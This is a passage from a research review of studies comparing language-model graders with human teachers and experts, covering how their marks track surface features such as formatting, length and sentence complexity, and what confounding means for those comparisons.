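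Some judges rate only how much help a reply gives, not how good the help is. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, built a classifier to do this and applied it to 14,637 chatbot replies to students in a university course on AI. Its "scaffolding level" runs from 0 for no real help, through prompting, hinting and explaining, to 4 for a complete solution that the student can use directly. Neagu and colleagues' rubric would give a complete solution the lowest score, so "scaffolding scores" from the two studies can't be meaningfully compared.

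Two researchers independently labelled 300 replies and agreed with a kappa of 0.901. The classifier, a prompted version of GPT-4o-mini, reached only 0.527 against their agreed labels on the 150 replies set aside for testing. Disagreement between the researchers can't explain this gap. However, they were applying a scale they had developed, so their kappa shows how consistently people can apply a shared definition rather than how well ordinary teachers would agree.

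The classifier mislabelled 73 of the 300 replies, and 57 of those were complete solutions that it called explanations. It made this mistake with about a third of all the complete solutions. To tell the two apart, a reader has to check whether the reply has already done the student's own assignment. An explanation with sample code can look much like a finished answer, so a classifier that relied on appearance might well confuse them, but Lee and colleagues didn't test whether that was the reason.

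### Curriculum units and lesson plans

In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 evaluate 12 school science units. Each model scored each unit from 0 to 3 on nine aspects, including scientific accuracy and the use of students' ideas. It also gave reasons and suggested an improvement. Two science education experts then accepted or rejected each part of the 324 evaluations.

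The experts accepted 86.1% of the models' reasoning but only 69.6% of their scores. Most of this gap comes from one model, so it may not mean that models in general identify the right things but assign the wrong scores.

| Model | Average score out of 3 | Scores accepted | Reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

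Excluding Claude, the experts accepted 88.4% of the model graders' reasoning and 85.7% of their scores. Claude graded more strictly than the experts thought right.

The other two models' results are less impressive than they look. He and colleagues deliberately chose units from well-regarded programs, so the study can't show whether Gemini or GPT-4o would have recognized a poor one. A grader could do well by giving top marks to nearly every unit, and Gemini came close to doing that. The experts also saw each model's score and reasons before giving their verdict, which makes agreement more likely.

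The two experts often disagreed about which evaluations to accept. Their kappa ranged from 0.29 for physical science to 0.49 for Earth science. In one physical science lesson, third-graders build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because the children predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing explicitly prompts the children to use ideas such as force, and the lesson could turn into arts and crafts. An average of 2 would hide their disagreement about whether a science lesson has to bring out its concepts explicitly.

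The models' scores differed in a similar way for a lesson in which fifth-graders design insulation to keep water warm. Gemini gave it a 3 for having students revise their work using temperature data. Claude gave it a 1, partly because students didn't have to explain why their designs worked. That criticism is about substance, though it came from the model that agreed least with the experts' scores. But Claude also faulted the lesson for not requiring explicit links to categories in the national science standards, so its score may reflect missing labels as well as missing understanding.

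*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-designed AI systems produce better lesson activities. It compared a single simple prompt, a chain of AI agents with specialized roles, and a group of agents that criticized each other's drafts. Twenty mathematics and science teachers scored the activities on four criteria and wrote comments. In the comments, they clearly favored the group's activities, praising their creativity, real-world settings and ready-made worksheets. They often found the single prompt's activities incomplete and the chain's generic. A model judge gave the three systems similar scores, with average totals that never differed by more than 0.7 points out of 11.

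The teachers seem to have noticed something that the model missed, but their scores barely separated the systems either. Their average totals were 10.05 for the group, 9.55 for the single prompt and 9.05 for the chain, and the differences were not significant on a standard test. The teachers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of −0.016. Their clear preference appeared only in their comments, and the published results for the model judge are all scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rubric failed to capture much of what teachers value.

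The teachers and the model judge differed on one criterion, active learning. The teachers rated the group's activities higher than the chain's, though the difference was only just significant. The model judge gave full marks on this criterion to all 120 activities it scored, including the 30 that the teachers saw.

The model judge scored scaffolding nearly as generously. Four criteria on a second rubric, which only the model used, covered matters such as activating prior knowledge and giving clear guidance. Average scores ranged from 15.4 to 16 out of 16. Because nearly everything got full marks, we can't tell from the scores whether the judge gives more weight to form or to the order of ideas. The teachers mentioned both in their comments, praising the chain's activities for a "step by step approach" and for beginning with investigation instead of direct instruction.

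### The evidence behind a rating

Two judges can give the same score for different reasons. To check for this, *LLM-Human Alignment in Evaluating Teacher Questioning Practices* (Hou, Fütterer and colleagues, 2025) compares the passages that a trained rater and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, marked as evidence. The rater and the models scored the teacher's questions in 28 sixteen-minute segments of German mathematics lessons on quadratic equations, from 1 (mostly recall) to 4 (an emphasis on analysing and justifying).

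GPT-4o came closest to the scores of the rater Hou and colleagues chose, with a weighted kappa of 0.33, when prompted to identify and classify the questions before scoring. With a basic prompt, its kappa was 0.17. The rater's agreement with others who scored the same segments was higher, at 0.48, but the average across all 14 raters in the wider German study was only 0.23. With a different rater, the human figure might have been much lower, and the model's might have changed too.

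The models and the rater agreed even less about the evidence for the scores. The researchers measured this agreement by dividing the number of characters that both a model and the rater had marked by the number that either had marked. The best result was 0.14, from o1, even though its scores were further from the rater's than GPT-4o's were.

Part of the problem is that people highlight different amounts of text around the same question. Under a looser rule that counted any overlap in the same part of the transcript as a match, o1 found 52% of the rater's passages, but only 29% of its own selections matched one of the rater's.

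Both the rater and the models tended to mark explicit questions. In one excerpt that Hou and colleagues discuss, o1 also marked brief requests for the next number in a calculation, which the rater had skipped. The rater marked some indirect prompts that o1 missed, including one that began "now we substitute this into". A reader can spot an explicit question without following the mathematics, so this pattern is consistent with the model relying more on surface form than the rater did.

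Other explanations are possible, though. The rater had watched the video, whereas the models had only the transcript. The rater's highlights were also working notes, made while scoring several other aspects of the lesson, so the rater may have left out questions that didn't seem worth recording. Some of o1's extra selections may have been good evidence.

### Where visible structure comes in

None of these studies shows that visible structure caused a disagreement, because none changed the form of a text while keeping its content the same. Visible structure might even increase agreement. Some of the criteria that Srinivasa and colleagues collected concern style and tone, with headings and bullet points as examples of suitable style. If an expert and a model both passed a reply for its headings, they would agree without judging how well it teaches.

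Model graders and experts can also agree when the criteria they share are flawed. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT designed to help students learn, scored 46.9% on the benchmark, compared with 55.3% for ordinary GPT-5. This is partly because study mode often explains only part of the answer and then asks the student a question, so it misses criteria that a fuller reply would meet. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't suit such replies, although they found study mode's complete replies weaker too. An expert who applied the same criteria would also mark down the partial replies, even if stopping to ask a question was better teaching.

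Edgell and colleagues provide some evidence against a large effect of formatting, at least on their benchmark. The models they tested nearly always passed surface criteria, such as formatting and staying on topic, while harder criteria separated the stronger models from the weaker ones. Formatting criteria therefore can't explain much of the ranking. Neat formatting could still have influenced the grader's verdicts on the other criteria, but the researchers didn't test for this.

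Srinivasa and colleagues labelled every criterion by what it tests, such as style and tone, factual accuracy, or fit to the student's level, but their published agreement figures combine these categories. Their data could provide a more direct clue if agreement were calculated separately for each category. If their grader matched the experts well on style but poorly on fit to the student, there would be reason to suspect that it judges form more reliably than teaching.

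## Do machine marks follow surface features that human marks do not?

In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American education researcher, built a program called Project Essay Grade to mark essays. It couldn't follow an argument, so it measured features that tend to accompany good writing, such as the number of words, the number of commas and the average word length. Page worked out which weighted combination of these measures best predicted the marks people had given a set of essays, then used the same weights to mark new ones. He called the qualities he cared about "trins", for intrinsic, and the measurable stand-ins "proxes", for approximations.

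Critics objected that students could produce the surface features a program measured without the qualities those features stood for. Students who knew that longer essays scored higher could pad theirs, and students who knew that certain wording scored higher could memorize stock phrases. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that later systems such as e-rater drew a similar complaint, because they too relied on features such as length, varied vocabulary and complex sentences.

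Researchers do not give a prompted language model a list of features to count, so they measure the features themselves and check which ones rise and fall with its marks. The studies below mostly did this with the original texts, rather than changing a text and marking it again.

### Three universities, 761 assignments

In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, part of a project called OpRaise, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine marks on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. Staff had already marked all the assignments for students' degrees. According to *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a University of Cambridge news release from May 2026, 125 students volunteered them.

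GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100 without seeing any marked examples. The researchers used about a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model, and tested the marks on the other 608. They also averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models, to make a combined machine mark. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the project's report, gives these results for combined marks:

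| University | Same degree band as the human mark | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Of the five degree bands, the most common here was the upper second, for marks in the 60s. A marker who gave every assignment in the test set an upper second would have matched the human band 53% of the time at Cambridge and 36% of the time at Manchester Metropolitan. The models matched the human band more often than that at Cambridge but not at Manchester Metropolitan, although their rank correlation there shows that they could tell better work from worse to some extent.

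Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the study can't show how closely two of these markers would have matched. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of a UK psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. The Cambridge figure is within that range, but the Manchester Metropolitan figure is below it.

Corsi and colleagues found that the mix of grades accounted for only 12% of the difference in the models' average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Their later analysis doesn't support the university's news release, which suggests that the models did better at Cambridge because marks there had the narrowest range. The rest of the difference arose because the models made larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan on work in the same band. The Cambridge essays came from exams and the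 Manchester Metropolitan work was coursework, but the study can't separate that difference from others between the universities.

### The pull towards middling marks

All three models gave weak work too much and strong work too little, compared with the human marks.

| Human mark | Average machine mark, compared with the human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 higher |
| 50 to 59 | 2.9 higher |
| 60 to 64 | 1.7 lower |
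| 65 to 69 | 3.9 lower |
| 70 or above | 11.9 lower |

When human markers placed two assignments 10 marks apart, the models placed them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. The gap would shrink somewhat with any second marker. If two people's marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, an essay that the first person puts 10 marks above average will, on average, be only 6 marks above average with the second, because part of the first person's high mark came from luck or personal taste. The models shrank the gap much further because their marks were also bunched together, with a standard deviation between 0.46 and 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university.

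Averaging the models didn't help much, because they tended to make the same errors. All three differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared bias. It could also partly reflect mistakes in the human marks, because if a human marker misjudged an essay that all three models judged correctly, the models would appear to share an error.

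### Five features and twenty

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment. One was word count, and the others covered vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, connections between sentences, and errors. After a strict correction for testing so many features at once, human marks correlated reliably with five of them: sophisticated vocabulary, two readability formulas, grammar errors, and spelling errors. The combined machine mark correlated with 20, in the same directions as the human marks. The machine correlation was larger than the human one for 28 of the 33 features.

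The contrast between five and 20 exaggerates the difference. By a rough calculation, a correlation had to reach about 0.15 to remain significant after the correction. A feature that correlated at 0.14 with human marks and 0.16 with machine marks would therefore count only for the machine marks. Human marks also vary with who is marking and on what day, which weakens their correlations even with features that markers do reward. The models gave almost the same mark each time they re-marked an assignment, and averaging three of them removed more random variation.

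The pattern also depended on the university. Machine marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham. If models generally followed surface features more than people do, the pattern should have appeared at Nottingham too.

Many of the features overlap, so Corsi and colleagues merged them into six components and estimated how each related to the marks, adjusting for university. Three components were related to the marks, and the figures below are the extra marks that went with a one-unit increase in each.

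| Component | Human mark | Combined machine mark |
|---|---|---|
| Length and density of information | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Rich and varied vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.34 |

Together with the university, the six components explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined machine marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. For each model alone, the figure was between 32% and 36.5%, so averaging doesn't account for most of the gap. Being longer and denser gained an assignment slightly fewer marks from the models than from people. But the machine marks varied less, so a similar gain accounted for a larger share of their variation.

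Sentence complexity is the best candidate for a feature that models reward and people don't. Even here the human figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.34. An effect as large as the machines' is at the very edge of that range. Corsi and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference between the human and machine figures.

Length seems to be related to human marks in one analysis but not the other. Word count wasn't among the five features, yet the component that includes length was the strongest predictor of human marks. Differences between the universities probably explain part of this. Cambridge assignments were the shortest, averaging 1,325 words compared with 1,730 at Manchester Metropolitan, and had the highest marks. Pooling the universities could therefore hide a tendency for longer work to get higher marks within each one, and only the component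 analysis adjusts for university. The component result also makes it hard to maintain OpRaise's earlier description of the links between language and human marks as "broadly negligible".

None of the 33 features counts headings, lists or numbered steps. The closest to signposting is the use of connectives, which are words and phrases that link ideas. OpRaise reports that machine marks were higher where more of the wording connected ideas, but in the later analysis the cohesion component predicted neither human nor machine marks. All three universities also listed style, structure and presentation among their marking criteria, so markers were partly supposed to reward how an assignment reads.

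### Do models favor long work or short work?

Mathew and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about length. They had six older or smaller models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and from Llama 2 to Llama 4, score 5,269 essays by American school students and by undergraduates learning English. On school essays marked by two people, the weighted kappa between the two was 0.72. No model exceeded 0.30 with either marker, and the best figure on the undergraduates' essays was 0.34. The models scored short, underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and scored long, well-developed essays with small errors lower.

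These findings are compatible with a model that gives longer essays more marks. Suppose people give a short essay 45 and a long one 75, while a model gives them 55 and 65. The model gives the longer essay 10 more marks, but it overrates the short one and underrates the long one. Mathew and colleagues also found that models avoided extreme scores and that the essays people scored highly tended to be much longer. A model that merely kept its marks in a narrower range would therefore appear to favour short essays, whether or not length affected its marks.

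The UK results fit the same account. Longer, denser assignments earned higher marks from both models and people, but the increase was slightly smaller in the machine marks. On this evidence, the common complaint that models over-reward length isn't quite right for student essays.

The evidence about small errors is weaker. Mathew and colleagues read essays that models and people scored very differently, and noticed that models often marked down excellent ones while mentioning spelling or punctuation in their feedback. However, a language checker found at least one error in every essay with the top human score. Finding errors in the essays that models marked down therefore doesn't show that the errors lowered the marks. The researchers suggest that people forgive small errors when the argument is good, but acknowledge that existing datasets can't test this. Errors did matter to the UK markers,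 since spelling and grammar were two of the five features that correlated with their marks.

### What a correlation leaves out

Even a clear correlation between structure and scores wouldn't show that a grader rewards structure. Students who organize their work well often know more too, so structure and substance tend to go together. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose that a grader's scores follow this rule:

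score = a × substance + b × structure + error

Here a is what the grader gives for each unit of substance, b is what it gives for each unit of structure, and the error has nothing to do with either. A researcher who can measure structure but not substance fits a line that predicts the score from structure alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of score and structure divided by the variance of structure, which works out as:

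slope = b + a × d

The extra term, d, is the slope of substance on structure. An essay with one more unit of structure gains b marks for that structure, and it also tends to have d more units of substance, each worth a marks.

For example, three graders each mark the same 100 essays, half with headings and half without. The essays with headings contain six sound ideas on average and the others contain four, so the difference, d, is 2.

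| Grader | Marks per sound idea (a) | Marks for headings (b) | Difference a researcher would find (b + 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Teacher | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Model 1 gives no marks for headings and Model 2 gives four, but both give essays with headings 10 more marks on average. The average difference is therefore a misleading measure of how much a grader rewards headings, especially when comparing Model 1 with the teacher. Model 1's marks follow headings more closely than the teacher's do, even though the teacher rewards headings and Model 1 does not. This is because Model 1 gives more marks for ideas, which tend to be better in essays with headings.

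Confounding can also hide a bias. If weaker students relied more on headings, d would be negative. With d at −2, if a grader gave two marks per idea and four for headings, its scores would show no relationship with headings.

The UK study therefore can't show whether longer assignments earned higher machine marks because of their length or because they contained more argument. It also can't show that models reward surface features more than people do, even where machine marks track those features more closely. It doesn't measure conceptual sequencing either. Some of its features record whether neighboring sentences share words or subjects, but an explanation can have these links throughout and still present the rule before the reason.

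### Measuring understanding separately

One way to reduce confounding is to measure the substance of each answer and hold it constant. Feser and Tschisgale (2026) did this in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, using 116 short answers by ninth-graders in Hamburg. The students had to explain why one astronaut can't hear another shouting in space but can hear him faintly once their helmets touch. To give an invented example, "no air so no noise, but helmets touch and it goes through" expresses most of the physics badly but does contain it.

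A trained expert scored each answer from 0 to 2 for understanding, ignoring the language, and from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring the physics. Spelling and punctuation didn't count. Eleven automated graders then scored understanding alone. Nine were classifiers trained on scored answers. The other two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, received the expert's scoring scheme in a prompt. The graders gave the same score as the expert 67% to 78% of the time.

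Feser and Tschisgale asked whether weak language made a grader more likely to score an answer too low. They had to adjust for the expert's score because a grader can't score an answer too low if the expert gave it a 0, or too high if the expert gave it a 2. Better-written answers also tended to show more understanding (a correlation of 0.50). Without the adjustment, well-written answers could seem more prone to underestimation because more of them had expert scores above 0.

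With the adjustment, all eleven graders were more likely to underestimate answers with weaker language. Each one-point drop in language quality multiplied the odds of underestimation by between 1.3 and 3.9, depending on the grader. The result was statistically significant for only five graders, and all eleven scored the same 116 answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from eleven separate studies would be. Strong language rarely went with scores that were too high, so the graders seem to have underrated the understanding in poorly written answers more than they overrated it in fluent ones.

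This is better evidence of a language bias than the UK correlations, but some confounding may remain. The understanding score has only three levels, so two answers with a score of 1 can differ in how much physics they contain, and the better-written one may contain more. The study also doesn't show that machines are worse than teachers. It compared the machines with an expert trained to judge understanding separately from language, and Feser and Tschisgale cite earlier research in which science teachers showed much the same bias.

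### When people can't agree on the order

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had up to five recent models mark physics answers, essays and plots. The models ranked the answers and plots much as people did, but not the essays.

| Work | Rank correlation between individual models and human marks |
|---|---|
| University exam answers, no solution supplied | 0.61 to 0.69 |
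| School and textbook answers, no solution supplied | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| School and textbook answers, correct solution supplied | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Plots produced with code | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Essays, no guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Essays, with guidance and marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |

Language models had written all the exam, school and textbook answers, so real students' answers might be harder to mark. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the contrast to how clearly each task defines a correct response. A calculation has a correct answer and a plot needs labelled axes, but an essay marker has to balance relevance, argument and style.

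The human markers also barely agreed on the order of the essays. Five people marked 55 scripts, each containing five short essays, and the average correlation between two markers was 0.054. By the standard formula, even a perfect judge of whatever quality the markers were all responding to would be expected to correlate at only about 0.39 with their average mark. The models' correlations were lower than that, but with 55 scripts the uncertainty is large, and the result is weak evidence about whether models can judge essays that people mark consistently. At Cambridge, where the psychology essays were longer, the combined machine mark correlated at 0.65 with the human mark.

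The physics essays also show why a small average error can be poor evidence of good marking. Without examples, the models marked far more harshly than people, averaging 52.4 against 66.3. When the models were given scripts that people had marked at five different levels, the average error of their combined mark fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than the average difference of 6.8 between two human markers. But their ranking of the scripts didn't improve, because they had only learned roughly where the marks should fall.

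Yeadon and colleagues report cases in which models seem to have rewarded appearance. When no solution was supplied, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that human markers had given zero. These answers typically had sensible units and formatting but a wrong number, and the researchers suggest that the models accepted them because they looked right. One of their examples suggests another reason. The answer put the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool at 4,198,320 newtons instead of 28 million. The smaller number is exactly the force of the water alone, without the air pressing down on it. A marker who checked the arithmetic but overlooked the air would also have accepted it.

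Another result counts against the idea that machine markers simply prefer polished prose. Language models wrote some of the physics essays, and the machine markers usually scored these lower than the students' essays. Human markers gave the two groups almost the same average, 66.4 for the language models' essays and 66.2 for the students'. But the two groups may differ in much more than polish, so this result doesn't show how machine markers respond to form.

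### When the rubric pays for form

Human graders can also give high marks for form if the rubric awards points for it. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates who specialized in Korean language and literature scored 30 Korean essays, six by students and 24 by language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44.

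Two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of the models' lead over the students. Following spelling norms added 4.72 points, and using a suitable level of formality added 3.47. All three readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling norms. Complete paragraphs, the criterion closest to visible structure among the largest contributors, added another 2.47 points. The students had the highest averages for natural Korean phrasing and creative content, but the readers agreed poorly on both.

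The rubric gave expression 50 of its 100 points, whereas the national framework the readers adapted gives it 10 of 45. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because there were so few student essays and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models.

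## What happens to the score when only the form or only the substance is changed?

A researcher can avoid most confounding by editing a text and scoring it again. If two explanations contain the same ideas and only one has a numbered list, the list is the most likely reason for any difference in their scores. Language models usually do the editing, which is the hard part because a rewrite that adds a list can also change the wording, length or emphasis.

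### People like lists too

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, altered chatbot answers one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. In their example of list formatting, one answer gives three benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other gives the same three in a numbered list. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an original answer with more of the feature, then rewrote that version with less of it. Because both answers were rewrites, any general effect of rewriting should have cancelled out.

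Three prompted model graders and four reward models judged the pairs. A reward model learns from people's choices to give an answer a single quality score, and developers use them to train chatbots. For 100 pairs per feature, three paid online annotators also chose the answer they preferred, and the majority decided.

The reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the annotators preferred it at least as often. The models disagreed with the majority of annotators on about 15% of the structure pairs (12.6% in a later part of the paper), the lowest rate for any feature, compared with more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness.

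This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Two judges who each picked the list at random in 89.5% of pairs would disagree on only about 19% of them (2 × 0.895 × 0.105). The reward models disagreed with the annotators slightly less often than that. They generally scored lists higher, as the annotators did, but there is little evidence that their scores matched the annotators' judgments about when a list helps.

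The annotators weren't teachers, and they were comparing answers to everyday questions. A list suits items that can go in any order, such as three benefits of exercise, whereas the steps of an explanation depend on each other. Their instructions also asked them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them more aware of lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model could learn from this to treat lists as a sign of quality, although the structured answers may also have been better in other ways. When the researchers retrained the models with extra examples in which the worse answer had the list, the models' disagreement with people about structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

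### Formatting on the worse answer

A grader that favors lists does little harm if it still chooses the better explanation. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether formatting could outweigh quality. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. A model stripped attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. They then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong.

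| Judge | Correct before the edit | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 86.2% | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | 86.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.8% | 41.1% |
| Auto-J-13B, a model trained specially for judging | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 biases, including biases towards longer answers and towards whichever answer came first. Formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often than any other bias did.

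These percentages probably overstate the effect, because any rewrite will change some close decisions at random, and the measure counts only changes from right to wrong. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 judgments from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. In the formatting test alone, Claude judged 267 of 304 pairs correctly before the edit, then got 59 of those wrong after it. Even if it had corrected all 37 of its original errors, its accuracy would have fallen by 7 percentage points. The same calculation for Kimi K2 and o4-mini doesn't rule out that their accuracy stayed the same.

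The selection of pairs may have hidden part of the effect. Zhou and colleagues began with 500 pairs and kept only those in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the originally better answer after the edit. If formatting swayed Gemini too, this step would have removed some of the most persuasive examples. No people judged the edited pairs, so the experiment shows that formatting can mislead model graders, but not that it misleads them more than it misleads teachers.

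Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for biases. One model adds a suspected bias to the worse of two answers, examines the judge's mistakes for signs of other biases, and tries those next. The biases found this way raised the error rates of seven fairly small open models by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, even though the models had made the fewest errors there beforehand. However, Lai and colleagues kept only the biases that raised errors on the same test questions, so the average was bound to go up. The average also combines many biases, such as a preference for novelty, and doesn't show how much formatting contributed.

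### When experts split

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compares model graders with professionals in the field. It covers two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents. One was a single request, and the other was a series of prompts that told the model to uncover hidden assumptions, notice what was missing, find patterns and challenge its conclusions. The paper calls this series "scaffolding", meaning a way of prompting a model rather than support for a learner.

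The 758 documents were about machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 favored the structured analyses over those from a single request by 15.6% to 32.0%, and judges based on two other models favored them by 7.6% to 26.9%. When models picked the better analysis without scoring criteria, they chose the structured one 96.2% of the time. Of four experts who didn't know which method had produced which analysis, two preferred the single-request analyses because they were more concrete and stuck closer to the facts, one preferred the structured analyses for their deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

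The model judges gave the structured method its biggest advantage for bringing out assumptions. The experts who preferred the simpler method thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. But a student may need to hear an assumption that is obvious to a hand surgeon, so a teacher choosing an explanation for that student may well agree with the models. The two methods produced different content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of form, and four experts are too few to show what experts in general prefer.

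### Scores that hardly moved

Some model graders' scores change very little with how an answer is written. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that scores students' personal and professional skills. In one question, two friends leading a group project clash over a strict schedule, and students say how they could have worked better with the group. Models from the GPT-5 series check the answer for particular behaviors, such as ways of resolving conflict, and a conventional statistical formula converts the results into a score from 1 to 5.

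Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in several ways and had the system score them again. The original answers averaged 3.11. Cohen's d, in the last column, is the change in score divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Change to the answer | New average | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Add a restatement of the scenario | 3.12 | 0.01 |
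| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Rewrite at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewrite at a reading level just above high school | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Corrupt 30% of the characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed their scores. Repeating the whole answer lowered scores, whereas an earlier automated scorer had given repeated answers 0.93 points more on a six-point scale. In one example, an answer scored 4.6 both before and after the researchers rewrote it in short sentences and plain words, which lowered its reading level from roughly twelfth grade to second grade. The system did respond to substance. The average score fell to 1.69 when Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill.

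This is good evidence that padding and plain writing can have little effect on a model grader's scores. It is less informative about visible structure, because none of the edits added numbering, headings or lists. Walsh and Ivan use "structure" to mean the length and complexity of sentences. The stock sentence somewhat resembles a memorized signpost and raised scores slightly, but its content is also relevant to the skills being tested. No people scored the altered answers, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. These models detect specified behaviors, and a grader that gives an overall verdict might be more sensitive to form.

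Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, made a similar edit to literary prose and got nearly the opposite result. DeepSeek R1 gave passages from five famous novels scores out of 10, then scored versions Moëll had deliberately made worse. Breaking complex sentences into simpler ones lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points over five runs. Replacing sophisticated words with common ones, such as "spiteful" with "mean" in the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lowered them by only 0.41. The loss from simpler sentences varied a lot by author, and a passage by F. Scott Fitzgerald lost 6.2 points.

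A grader's reaction to the same kind of edit may depend largely on what the grader is supposed to measure. Sentence complexity is plausibly part of literary quality, but not of knowing how to settle a dispute between friends. The texts and models also differed between the two studies, so the comparison isn't controlled. Moëll collected no human ratings, and readers might have taken off just as many points. The model may also have recognized the originals, since in an earlier part of the study it named the author or the book in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages.

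### An essay judge that couldn't see the headings

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people write better with AI if the software first asks them to set goals and break the task into parts. This part of the software is the paper's "scaffold". The study was not designed to examine bias in grading. Each of 297 people wrote two workplace briefs with help from a chatbot. About half had the extra questions for the first brief, and nobody had them for the second. GPT-5.4 scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities.

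In a first round of scoring, layout helped predict the judge's scores even after the researchers accounted for human ratings, and briefs written with the extra questions had more headings. Kewenig and colleagues therefore removed all formatting before the final scoring but kept the words and sentence order. For 107 of the briefs, they could compare the judge's scores with those of paid online raters, who had seen the formatting. The table shows how many more points briefs received, on average, when their writers had used the extra questions for their first brief.

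| What the raters scored | People, with formatting | GPT-5.4, without formatting |
|---|---|---|
| First brief, all seven qualities | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Second brief, all seven qualities | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| First brief, organization only | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| First brief, feasibility only | 1.20 | 0.00 |

The people and the model read different versions of the proposals, so the gap between their scores could come from the formatting or from the judges. The result for organization is consistent with people rewarding formatting more than models do. But the largest gap was for feasibility, and it isn't obvious why headings would make a plan look more feasible. People may have noticed something in the proposals that the model missed.

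The model's scores also covered a narrower range, moving by about 0.375 points for every point on the human scale. On the model's scale, the human advantage of 0.44 would be about 0.17. That is still more than the model's 0.07, but it is within the model's 95% confidence interval of −0.08 to 0.21. To find out what caused the gap, Kewenig and colleagues would have needed people and the model to score both versions of each brief.

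### Faults planted in explanations

*EduEVAL-DB* changed the substance instead, using GPT-5 to answer school questions in the style of six kinds of teacher. One was exemplary, and each of the others had a typical fault: rambling, leaving out important details, making confident errors, writing above the student's level, or being sarcastic and one-sided. Gemini 2.5 Pro then decided which faults each of 715 explanations had. It was given the question and the student's grade, but not the type of teacher.

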